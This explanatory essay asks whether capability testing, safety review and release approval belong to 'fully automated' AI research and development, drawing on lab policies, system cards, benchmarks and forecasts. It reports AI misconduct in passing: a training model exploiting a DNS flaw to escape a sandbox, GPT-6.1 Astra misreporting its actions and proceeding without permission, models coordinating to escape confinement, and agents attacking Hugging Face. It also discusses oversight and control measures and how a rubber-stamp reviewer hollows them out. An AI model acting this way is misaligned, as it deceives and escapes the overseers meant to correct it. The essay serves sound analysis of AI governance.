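# Whether evaluation, safety review and release decisions count as part of automated AI research and development

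## How a frontier model moves from research idea to release

Automated AI research and development is the use of AI systems to produce better AI models. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose models (called frontier models), already use their own models for a good deal of their coding and experimentation. Much of that work aims at algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to design and train a model rather than more computing power or data. Companies and forecasters want to predict when AI will do all of AI research and development, and any date they give depends on which tasks they include.

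Suppose AI systems do all the algorithmic work at a laboratory. They propose changes, write the code, run the experiments and include the successful changes in the next model. People still test what the model can do, review whether it is safe and approve its release. Two observers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the laboratory has fully automated its research and development, because one counts testing, safety review and release approval as part of it and the other does not.

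### The path of one model

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how its staff use AI agents, describes research as labour with the single goal of getting an improvement into a core model. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations to judge performance, build infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate successful ideas into a core training run. Anthropic's system cards, which report a new model's tests and safeguards, cover most of what happens after that. Together, these accounts suggest eight steps, though laboratories run several of them at once and often return to earlier ones.

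| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides today | What a "no" stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Earlier results, research priorities | A proposed change to design, data or training | Researchers and research leads | That idea |
| Experiment | The proposal, code, computing power | A measured effect, usually at small scale | The research team | That idea |
| Training run | Changes that worked, data, far more computing power | Snapshots: copies of the model saved during training | Laboratory leadership | The new model; other research continues |
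| Research evaluation | Snapshots | Scores on coding, mathematics and similar work | The research team | The current approach, which researchers then revise |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Snapshots, some without safeguards | Test results and expert ratings | Nobody yet; the output is evidence | Nothing by itself |
| Safety review | Those results, evidence about behaviour, planned safeguards | A judgement of the risk | A designated officer or committee | Release, internal use or training, depending on the finding |
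| Approval for internal use | Evidence that the model is safe to run inside the company | Access for staff | The company, after a review | The model's use in further research |
| Approval for release | The risk judgement and the final safeguards | Access for customers or the public | Company leadership | Public access |

In the hypothetical laboratory, AI does the first three steps and people do the last four. This makes most sense if AI runs the research evaluations and people run the tests for danger. "People run capability tests" could also mean that people score each snapshot and tell the AI systems which training method worked, but AI systems that cannot find out for themselves whether their changes helped are hardly doing all the algorithmic work.

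Safety judgements also happen earlier than the table suggests. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses whether a significant algorithmic advance is safe, and whether people can still monitor the resulting model, before using the advance in training. In late 2026 the company also delayed pre-training, the first large stage of a training run, from November to January while it strengthened its safeguards. People made this decision at the third step, before there was a new model to evaluate.

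### Three activities under one name

Laboratories use the word "evaluation" for activities with different purposes. The most routine is scoring, where a researcher might, for example, train a model with each of two versions of a method, run both models on the same coding problems, and keep the better version. OpenAI counts writing such evaluations among the ordinary steps of research, and it is hard to see how anyone could improve a model without them.

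Testers also check whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a network. Like other evaluations, these tests produce scores, but nobody is trying to raise them. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because they learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer.

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes judgement, and people could reach different decisions from the same results. The biology results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, illustrate this. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the score worth noting. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met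 all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, while even the "low concern" mark required all ten.

Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that the model may cross its lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making known kinds of weapon. It applied the matching protections as a precaution. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns a model that can substitute for the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon, and the evidence on this was mixed. In one exercise, biologists worked with specialists in language models on a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell these generalists' plans from those of plant pathologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Anthropic weighed these results against the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic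 judgement and tendency to make errors that only an expert would catch. It decided, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the successor model's card, thezvi describes the same procedure more bluntly, saying that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". He asks what higher number would have triggered the biology threshold. He still agrees with the company on CB-2, but rejects its conclusion about how much the model speeds up AI research.

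The three activities use some of the same test results. Anthropic, for example, bases its final determination partly on trends across the model snapshots it tested during training. The same test may therefore inform both a researcher's next experiment and an official's view of the risk, which is one reason people switch between meanings of "evaluation" without noticing.

### Use inside the laboratory

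*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. An internal model may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the customer version, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, including AI research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that OpenAI staff can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet, their workplace chat, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their most advanced systems internal for those systems' whole working lives.

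A model can help build its successor as soon as staff can use it internally, even if the developer never releases it to the public. How much this speeds up research is a separate question. The people who approve a model for internal use are therefore deciding whether it can enter this research loop. The loop can continue whether or not they also approve a public release.

Companies only recently began treating review before internal deployment as a formal step. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. In November, OpenAI sorted its safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

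### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, went through these steps out of order. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of the kind, before it let staff use an early version widely. (Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend.) Anthropic wanted assurance that the model would not do damage when it worked with internal systems. An unofficial summary of the card, *Section 4a*, links the review to a cross-functional team that included staff working on alignment and on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. The model passed, and staff had access from 24 February.

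Anthropic finished the full risk assessment later, on the final snapshot. Testing showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Under Anthropic's procedure, subject-matter experts write up such findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decisions under the company's policy on catastrophic risk, then determines how the model changes the overall assessment. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but it decided against general release and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The company noted that its policy on catastrophic risk did not require this restriction, so the release decision was separate from the risk assessment.

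The order of these decisions matters more to the research loop than the outcome. Anthropic began using the model internally after a one-day review, well before it had decided who outside the company would get access. Its later decision not to release the model generally did not affect the model's use in research, and Anthropic said it would keep monitoring the model's contributions to the company's own AI research and development.

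Safety review can affect training as well as public release. Anthropic renamed the card's "Release decision process" section and explained in a footnote that risk assessment also informs whether and how to continue training a model.

### How far a refusal reaches

OpenAI's rules distinguish between releasing a model and developing it. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun revising these rules. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of several developers'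 policies, the evaluation organisation METR likewise lists the conditions for halting development as a separate element.

Decisions not to proceed with a model vary in how much work they stop. In one case, on 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access from an environment meant to have none. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The pause completely stopped research on those models.

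In August OpenAI had taken a narrower step, restricting its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers largely moved their work to models that the restriction did not cover, and computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

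### Doing the work and holding the authority

Companies tend to give the task of testing a model and the authority to decide, based on the results, whether it may go ahead to different people. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. AI systems could do every task in that process, including drafting the recommendation, while a person kept the authority to reject it. Conversely, people could run every test by hand under a rule that any model scoring below a fixed threshold is released, in which case nobody would exercise judgement at the moment of release.

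Authority over these decisions could also lie outside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would let regulators block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release, according to Mathur. Under such a law, a laboratory that had automated every step from idea to finished model might still have to wait for an official's decision.

An AI system may be able to do a task without having permission to do it, as was the case with the model that reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI writes that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", which describes who made those decisions in September 2026 but leaves open whether an AI system could make them. Anthropic makes a claim about ability when it states that Mythos 5.1 is not close to substituting for its research scientists. A laboratory may require human approval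 because no AI system can judge the matter or because it will not let one try, and an outsider who sees only the approval cannot tell which.

"Full automation" usually means that AI does all of a defined body of work without needing people. A laboratory that requires a human signature needs a person to satisfy its own rule, but may or may not need one to do the work.

There are three ways to answer the question about the hypothetical laboratory. If evaluation and release lie outside research and development, the laboratory has fully automated its research, and people govern what comes out of it. If they lie inside, the laboratory has automated much of its research and development, but not all of it. The third way is to classify each step separately and give no single verdict. The research organisation Epoch AI, for instance, has a scale that runs from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI works end to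 end with little or no human involvement).

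## The case that evaluation and release lie outside

The argument for excluding evaluation and release from research and development starts with why forecasters care about full automation. They expect progress to speed up once it happens, so the definition should cover only the work that produces better models.

Hardly anyone argues outright that evaluation and release lie outside AI research and development. The case rests on what researchers include when they define or measure AI research, and on what those choices imply for a laboratory where people do only the testing and approving.

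### What the forecast depends on

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the expected acceleration as a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The paper focuses on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

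The paper uses a simple model to show what the forecast depends on. The quality of AI software, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the effective amount of research labour, λ reflects how much extra labour helps, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. Under full automation the labour consists of AI systems, so Chan and colleagues take E to be proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and if λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. With values averaged from published estimates (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after roughly a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and this version of the model ignores limits on computing power and data.

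Public release is not part of this calculation. Releasing a model to customers does not change its quality, and its developer can use it for research without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. To predict when research labour will start to grow along with software quality, a forecaster needs to know whether AI does the work that raises quality, but not who approves the launch.

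Approval for internal use is a harder case, because a new model cannot be used for research until someone approves it. A defender of this view can answer that many things hold up research without being part of it. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power and long training runs among the possible frictions, and a shortage of chips does not make a laboratory less automated. Waiting for permission could be the same sort of constraint, one that affects how fast an automated process runs. Chan and colleagues discuss such controls as policy, and their options for governments include safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues and limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They do not say whether a company's own approvals count as research and development, but their treatment is consistent with separating research from the rules that govern it.

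### The comparison with drug approval

Chemists design and make a drug, and a regulator then decides whether a company may sell it. If machines took over all the chemists' work, it would be natural to say that drug design was automated, even though the regulator still employed people. If the regulator rejected a drug, the machines would still have designed and made it.

The comparison works well for release approval and less well for testing. Drug companies run clinical trials before they apply for approval, and the industry counts those trials as part of development because they show whether a drug works. The analogy therefore supports placing the regulator's decision outside research and development but much of the testing inside it.

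A difference between AI and drugs also supports this view. An unreleased model may already be writing the code for its successor, while a drug awaiting approval does nothing to help chemists make the next one.

### Definitions that stop short of release

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support. It defines AI research and development as the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, and divides it into four stages: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. At the highest level of automation, teams of artificial researchers carry out all four stages, which do not include release approval.

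Chan, Padarath and colleagues measure human supervision separately, as oversight, which means understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A laboratory could therefore automate all four stages with a great deal of oversight or very little. However, their definition of AI research and development explicitly includes safety and security research, and one of its examples of a research idea is how a system might behave on a new evaluation.

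Other writers define the milestone by the people AI would replace or by the progress it would bring. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the term ASARA for AI that can fully automate AI research, specifically AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. An executive who approves releases is not obviously a researcher. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine companies with the same total computing power but different amounts of labour and time. They argue that if a company with fewer researchers and less time would make much less algorithmic progress, one with many automated researchers should make much more. Their comparison is of algorithmic progress, which a laboratory can make without releasing anything.

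Some definitions also cover later stages. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and online search, rates how far AI had taken over each part of the project's research and development, including deployment engineering. This is the technical work of putting a model into service, so an AI system could do all of it while a person decided whether to go ahead. The paper rates deployment engineering at level 4 out of 5, meaning that AI works independently towards objectives set by people, but rates the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at only level 2. The project's work was thus automated in roughly the opposite order to the hypothetical laboratory's. Definitions that require an AI system to build its successor alone give more support to the opposing view.

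### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, measures automation by how much output would fall if the people were gone. Farm output would still fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and harvesters greatly increase what farmers produce but cannot run without operators.

She distinguishes three thresholds. A field reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse. The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive.

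Cotra proposed a more specific test in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Under this test, the leading AI company has fully automated AI research and development if it could fire all its "members of technical staff", the usual job title for researchers and engineers, and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. She calls the figure arbitrary, and later placed the threshold somewhat beyond parity.

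In January she thought that progress would more or less stop without the technical staff, and she gave a 10 per cent chance that a company would pass the test by the end of the year. By March, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she was writing that she had underestimated AI capabilities. In her post on the three thresholds, she still expected AI agents left to themselves to get stuck within weeks, though she would not have been totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy. She also warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

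In Cotra's description of a company that passes the test, human researchers still set broad goals, each worth at least several years of one person's work, and thousands of AI agents run the experiments. This supports the case for leaving approval outside automated AI research and development. If research can count as fully automated when people choose its direction, it is hard to see why their approval of the finished model should change that.

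### The removal test in the hypothetical laboratory

Suppose a laboratory progresses at a rate of 100 with its people. The people leave, AI systems take over the testing and reviewing, and these systems miss some faults that the people would have caught. The faults waste experiments and progress falls to 80, a slowdown of 20 per cent, so the laboratory passes. At exactly 75 it would fail on Cotra's January wording, "less than 25%", but pass on her later paraphrase, "25% or less". At 80 the laboratory has not reached supremacy, but it has reached adequacy and almost certainly parity, since the AI systems do all the algorithmic work and removing them would surely slow progress by far more than 20 per cent.

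This result depends on the assumption that AI systems take over the approval step. Other assumptions give quite different results, as these invented figures show.

| What happens to the approval step | Rate of progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company abolishes it | 105 | Passes, and reaches supremacy |
| The rule stays, but nobody is left to approve | 0 | Fails, and does not reach adequacy |
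| AI systems take over the decision | 80 | Passes |
| The approvers stay, and only researchers and engineers leave | 100 | Passes |

If the company abolishes the approval step, research no longer has to wait and may speed up. If it keeps the step but removes the approvers, everything that needs their approval stops. The zero in the table depends on research itself needing approval, such as before each large training run. If only public release needed approval, launches would stop but progress on benchmarks would continue, and the result would depend on which of these the forecaster measured.

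Cotra's wording fits the third row best. In both posts she imagines AI systems taking over the work of the people who leave. But her measure is a poor guide to how well AI would review models for release. An AI reviewer that approved every model without examining it would cause no delays. Benchmark progress might then be faster than under a careful reviewer, because benchmarks do not measure the harm a bad decision causes.

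A defender of the view would choose the last row, which keeps the rules and the approvers fixed and removes only the people who do research. AI already does that work in the hypothetical laboratory, so nothing changes and the laboratory passes. This is a reasonable way to run the test, and the January wording gives it some support, since the executives who approve releases are not usually technical staff. But choosing this row assumes that approval lies outside research and development. The removal test can measure how far a body of work is automated only after someone has defined that work, so it cannot show what the definition should include.

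### The Vals RSI Index

The *Vals RSI Index* (2026), a benchmark from Vals AI, already stays roughly within these limits. It tests whether AI agents can do the research needed to build the next model. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. Vals AI takes this to include everything that goes into training a model, including architecture, algorithms, data, systems engineering and the design of evaluations.

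The index has four tasks, each with a fixed budget of time and computing power:

- **Compression:** shrink 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text as far as possible without losing any of it.
- **Language-model training:** improve a program that trains a small model, which Vals AI then scores on text the agent has never seen.
- **Harness engineering:** improve the prompts, tools and procedures around a fixed model that grades web applications.
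- **Post-training:** take an existing model and make it better at financial analysis.

An agent that only matches the starting point on a task scores 0, and one that achieves the best result possible in theory scores 1. A score of 0.5 means that it has equalled a reference result, which comes from published work, human graders or another model. Vals AI averages the four scores to get the index. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest index, about 0.38. It beat the published reference on language-model training, but no agent came close to the reference on harness engineering. The best harness agreed with the correct grades 81.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for the closest pair of human graders. Vals AI ran each agent only once per task, so small differences between agents mean little.

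None of the four tasks in the Vals AI index involves deciding whether a model is safe enough to use or release. An agent could get a perfect score while people kept making all of those decisions, so the index supports leaving release out of automated AI research and development. It does not support leaving out evaluation, because Vals AI lists evaluation design as part of the research and one of the four tasks is to build a better grader.

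### Evaluation as part of research

The main objection to this view is that researchers cannot improve a model without finding out which of their ideas worked. If automated AI research and development includes everything that produces better models, it must include capability evaluation.

The post-training results on the index show how much depends on evaluation. The original model scored 35.4 per cent on the financial tasks, and 18 of the 27 agents submitted something that scored lower, so an agent that returned the model unchanged would have beaten two-thirds of them. Some of these losses were small enough to be noise and others may have come from technical failures, but in at least one case poor evaluation was clearly to blame. The version that Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted scored only 3.5 per cent. The agent had chosen it using simulated exercises that tested whether the model completed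 its tasks but did little to check whether its answers were right.

Claude Fable 5.1 did better largely because it was more selective about what it submitted. It trained two modified versions of the model, found that neither gave better answers, and rejected both. It then submitted the original model with new instructions for financial work and scored 40 per cent. Running more experiments did not make up for choosing badly among them. In language-model training, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most of the other agents, including Fable 5.1, which recorded 47.

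People in the field already count checking results as part of AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), for example, mentions the growing use of AI to write tests and check code as part of automating AI research and development.

The best reply is to count evaluation as part of research and development only when it guides research, and to treat an official's reading of the results before approval as governance. The same test can serve both purposes, so the classification has to depend on how someone uses the result. The hypothetical laboratory then still counts as fully automated, as long as AI handles all the evaluation that guides its experiments.

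This reply supports the view only where reviewers do no more than approve or refuse a model, and safety reviewers often do more. If a reviewer finds that a model hides its mistakes, traces this to one part of the training data and recommends a change, that is safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include safety research in their definition, so a laboratory that depended on people for it would not have automated everything. If the reviewer only refuses approval and leaves AI systems to find the cause and fix it, the claim of full automation is much easier to defend. The refusal still influences the next model, but a regulator's rejection also influences what chemists try next, and that does not make the regulator a chemist.

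## The case that they lie inside

The case for including evaluation and release is that development means producing a model that someone can use. A model that nobody has tested or cleared is therefore unfinished, and the people who test and clear it are still developing it. Similarly, a drug company has no medicine to sell until a regulator approves the drug, even though the regulator does no chemistry. The case also rests on the word "full". If the research loop stops when the people leave, AI systems are not running it alone, however much of the work they do.

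Few writers defend this position directly. Most of the support for it comes from how companies describe their own work and from a 2026 change in when they review it.

### Unfinished models

Under the rules OpenAI described in November 2026, a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. A newly trained model starts in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without live internet access. Researchers can experiment on it there, but staff cannot yet give it practical work. In the hypothetical laboratory, then, the AI systems' part ends with a model in a sandbox, and people do the remaining work before anyone can use it.

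OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra fits this description. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal article in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company cancelled the model's release. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Testers found a fault and the model went back for more work, as happens with most products in development.

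The same episode shows a gap in the argument, which covers release only if "usable" means usable by customers. Cancelling the release did not stop the research loop, because the base model stayed in use. A laboratory that wants a new model mainly to help build the next one could call it usable as soon as staff had access, and public release would then add nothing to the model's development.

### A loop with nobody in it

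Forecasts about automated AI research concern a long series of development cycles, in which each new model helps to build the next. If a person must approve something in every cycle, the series ends when that person stops approving. Automating the rest of each cycle is therefore not enough to automate the series, just as a washing machine that runs one load by itself still needs someone to fill it for the next.

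On this reading of "full", automation has to cover all the work, including approval, since someone must read the evidence and decide. This offers a possible answer to the claim that waiting for approval is only a constraint, like a shortage of chips, because waiting for chips doesn't require anyone to make a judgement.

This argument covers fewer steps than the one about unfinished models. Approval for a training run or for internal use is part of the loop, but public release is not. Anyone who wants to count all of testing, safety review and release therefore needs both arguments.

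### What the companies count

The definition that seems to help this case most comes from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Read strictly, "fully autonomously" excludes a system that needs a person to test the successor or approve its training.

But Anthropic doesn't mention testing or approval in that definition, and the rest of the essay supports both sides. The company divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next). Neither list includes safety tests or release. In the future Anthropic imagines with full recursive self-improvement, it expects people to move most of their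 effort into "oversight, validation, and verification". It evidently thinks AI systems can build their successors by themselves while people check what they produce.

Two details still favour the inside view. First, Anthropic also describes a less advanced future in which AI does a substantial part of the work but people still set research directions and judge results. Some kinds of human judgement must therefore count against full automation, although Anthropic does not explain how judging a result differs from verifying it. Second, Anthropic writes that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress depends entirely on computing power and on how fast the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. A laboratory whose training runs wait for human reviewers does not match that description, so the checking Anthropic imagines would have to happen alongside the work without delaying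 it.

OpenAI has used the same term much more loosely. The company applied it to AI development that AI itself accelerates, in a policy document that thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, and reported early signs of this in today's systems. By that standard, a laboratory with many human reviewers could qualify. OpenAI's planned "automated AI researcher" would also work under human supervision, so that phrase does not exclude human involvement either.

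OpenAI's September description of research supports the case better, because the steps it lists include writing evaluations and catching unsafe behaviour during training. The company added that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any of them "can constrain the entire loop".

In an invented example, research succeeds only if five independent steps all succeed, and each step succeeds nine times in ten. The research then succeeds about 59 per cent of the time. If AI systems did four of the steps perfectly, while people still caught unsafe behaviour nine times in ten, the research would succeed 90 per cent of the time, and only improving the fifth step could raise that figure. It is hard to call research fully automated while people still do one of the steps it depends on.

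OpenAI's chain, though, ends when a successful idea enters a core training run. It does not include release approval, and the company mentions decisions to scale, pause or deploy separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws a similar line. It defines development as designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and deployment as releasing the system to certain users or using it for certain real-world tasks. By this definition, people at the hypothetical laboratory who built the filters and monitors that its models need would be doing development work, even if they never worked on an algorithm, but the executive who approved the release would not.

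### Review that decides whether training continues

Review is easiest to separate from research when it comes last. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On that definition, a safety case is about deployment, and someone could write it after the system was built.

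METR found that AI companies' safety policies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. At OpenAI, training itself came to depend on the findings after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It held back its largest planned run while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and gather more evidence of alignment. Those smaller runs served the safety review, but they were also ordinary research experiments. By September, OpenAI was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

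OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further by arguing that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

The procedure needs people at several points, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn:

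- A second member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- During training, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
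- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all the runs concerned.

OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them. The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the measures cover only reinforcement learning and leave internal and external deployment to other rules. A veto under them would stop a model's training partway through, before anyone had to decide whether to release it.

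In the hypothetical laboratory, such rules would put people in the middle of the AI systems' own work. The systems might invent a better training method, test it at small scale and prepare the large run, but would then have to wait for the leaders' review. Once the run began, it would continue only as long as somebody answered the alerts. Removing the people but keeping the rules would therefore bring progress to zero.

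Some of the work behind a safety case would also count as research no matter who did it. 卜's account includes manually reviewing datasets, adjusting the graders that score a model during training, and fixing training environments in which a model could earn high scores by cheating. All of these affect what the model learns, so anyone who does them is helping to make the model, and it would be odd to call that work "governance".

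A decision to stop a training run is harder to count as research. Leaders who make it are like a regulator who rejects a drug, and deciding earlier does not make them researchers. The argument from timing is therefore strong for testing and repair during training but weaker for approval. It does show that evaluation can take place before the research is finished.

People outside the company have started to examine training too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. Their first assessments concern models during training and internal use. One assessor, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. One claim it will test is that training gave models no incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions. If "full" automation means that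 the cycle needs no person at all, a run that had to wait for these assessors' findings would not be fully automated, even though OpenAI does not employ them. A test that removed only the company's technical staff would leave the assessors in place.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. Because the requirement would depend on capability, it would apply even to models a company had no plans to release. Altman and Brockman left open how to enforce the rule.

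### One remaining signature

Suppose AI systems at a laboratory do everything, including the tests, the safety case and the dissent report, except that one employee signs the recommendation about each new model within seconds, without reading it. If "full" automation means that no person takes part, this laboratory has not fully automated its research and development, and it can't do so while the employee keeps that job. A company could therefore avoid the label, perhaps to escape new legal duties, by paying one person to sign. It could also gain the label to impress investors by abolishing the signature, without improving its AI.

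The way to resolve this is to ask whether the employee's signature affects the decision. If the employee would approve any recommendation, the work does not need that person, and AI systems already make the decision. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra was different, because staff raised concerns about test results and the company cancelled the planned release.

This answer makes the label harder to apply, because anyone with access to the records can see who signed but not whether that person would ever have refused. A reviewer who has approved fifty models in a row may have found them all good, or may have stopped reading after the first few.

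### Approval that people keep by choice

Another difficulty is that even if AI systems one day judge risk as well as any person, a laboratory could still have good reasons to reserve the decision for people. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Both reasons would still hold if AI became the better judge. According to InfoCom, Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, and that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

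If a laboratory's work does not need people, and they are there only because the company or the public wants them, a forecaster who refused to call the laboratory fully automated would give a false impression of what its AI can do.

The answer depends on what "fully automated" rules out. In the table, AI systems do everything except what the left-hand column gives to people.

| What people do about approval | Full if nobody takes part? | Full if the work needs nobody? | Full if nobody would ever refuse? |
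|---|---|---|---|
| Review with care, because AI cannot | No | No | No |
| Review with care, although AI could do it as well | No | Yes | No |
| Sign everything unread | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the test is whether anybody takes part, one employee who approves everything is enough to make the work count as not automated. Whether the work needs people depends on the AI's ability, while whether anyone would ever refuse approval shows if people still control what enters the loop. They could lose that control well before AI is able to do the work, or long after. A label that applies only once people no longer make any of the decisions is useful because it marks that loss.

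Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Someone who is able and willing to refuse a successor can stop this process at any generation, provided they notice the misalignment. Without such a person, a fault can pass from one model to the next with no human check.

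Campaigners already treat decisions of this kind as worth protecting. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, points to decisions that the company's employees made around the Hugging Face attack, although none was about releasing a model. Employees had to decide how to test an unreleased model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, what to do when models coordinated to escape confinement, and how soon to resume training. The group argues that attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about such decisions.

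It is uncertain how long a company would keep human approval that it did not need. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, predicts that people will remove humans from the process once they no longer contribute to it, and that competition will put companies under heavy pressure to do so. If he is right, people would stop deciding soon after AI became able to decide, and the two definitions would give similar dates. In 2026, OpenAI accepted slower releases in return for its new requirements, and according to InfoCom it also said that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. These events do not test the prediction, because OpenAI's testers were still finding serious faults and the company still needed human judgement.

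## The case for classifying each step separately

Both of the previous answers start by deciding where research and development ends. A third approach is to leave that open and describe each step of the hypothetical laboratory's work separately, recording how much of the work AI does and who has the authority to approve or stop it. Observers who disagree about the boundary could still agree on the description.

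The table gives an example of such a description, with invented ratings on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. For an approval, the rating covers gathering evidence and preparing a recommendation, and the right-hand column covers the decision itself.

| Step | How far AI does the work | Who can approve or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and experiments | 5 | AI systems |
| Training run | 5 | AI systems |
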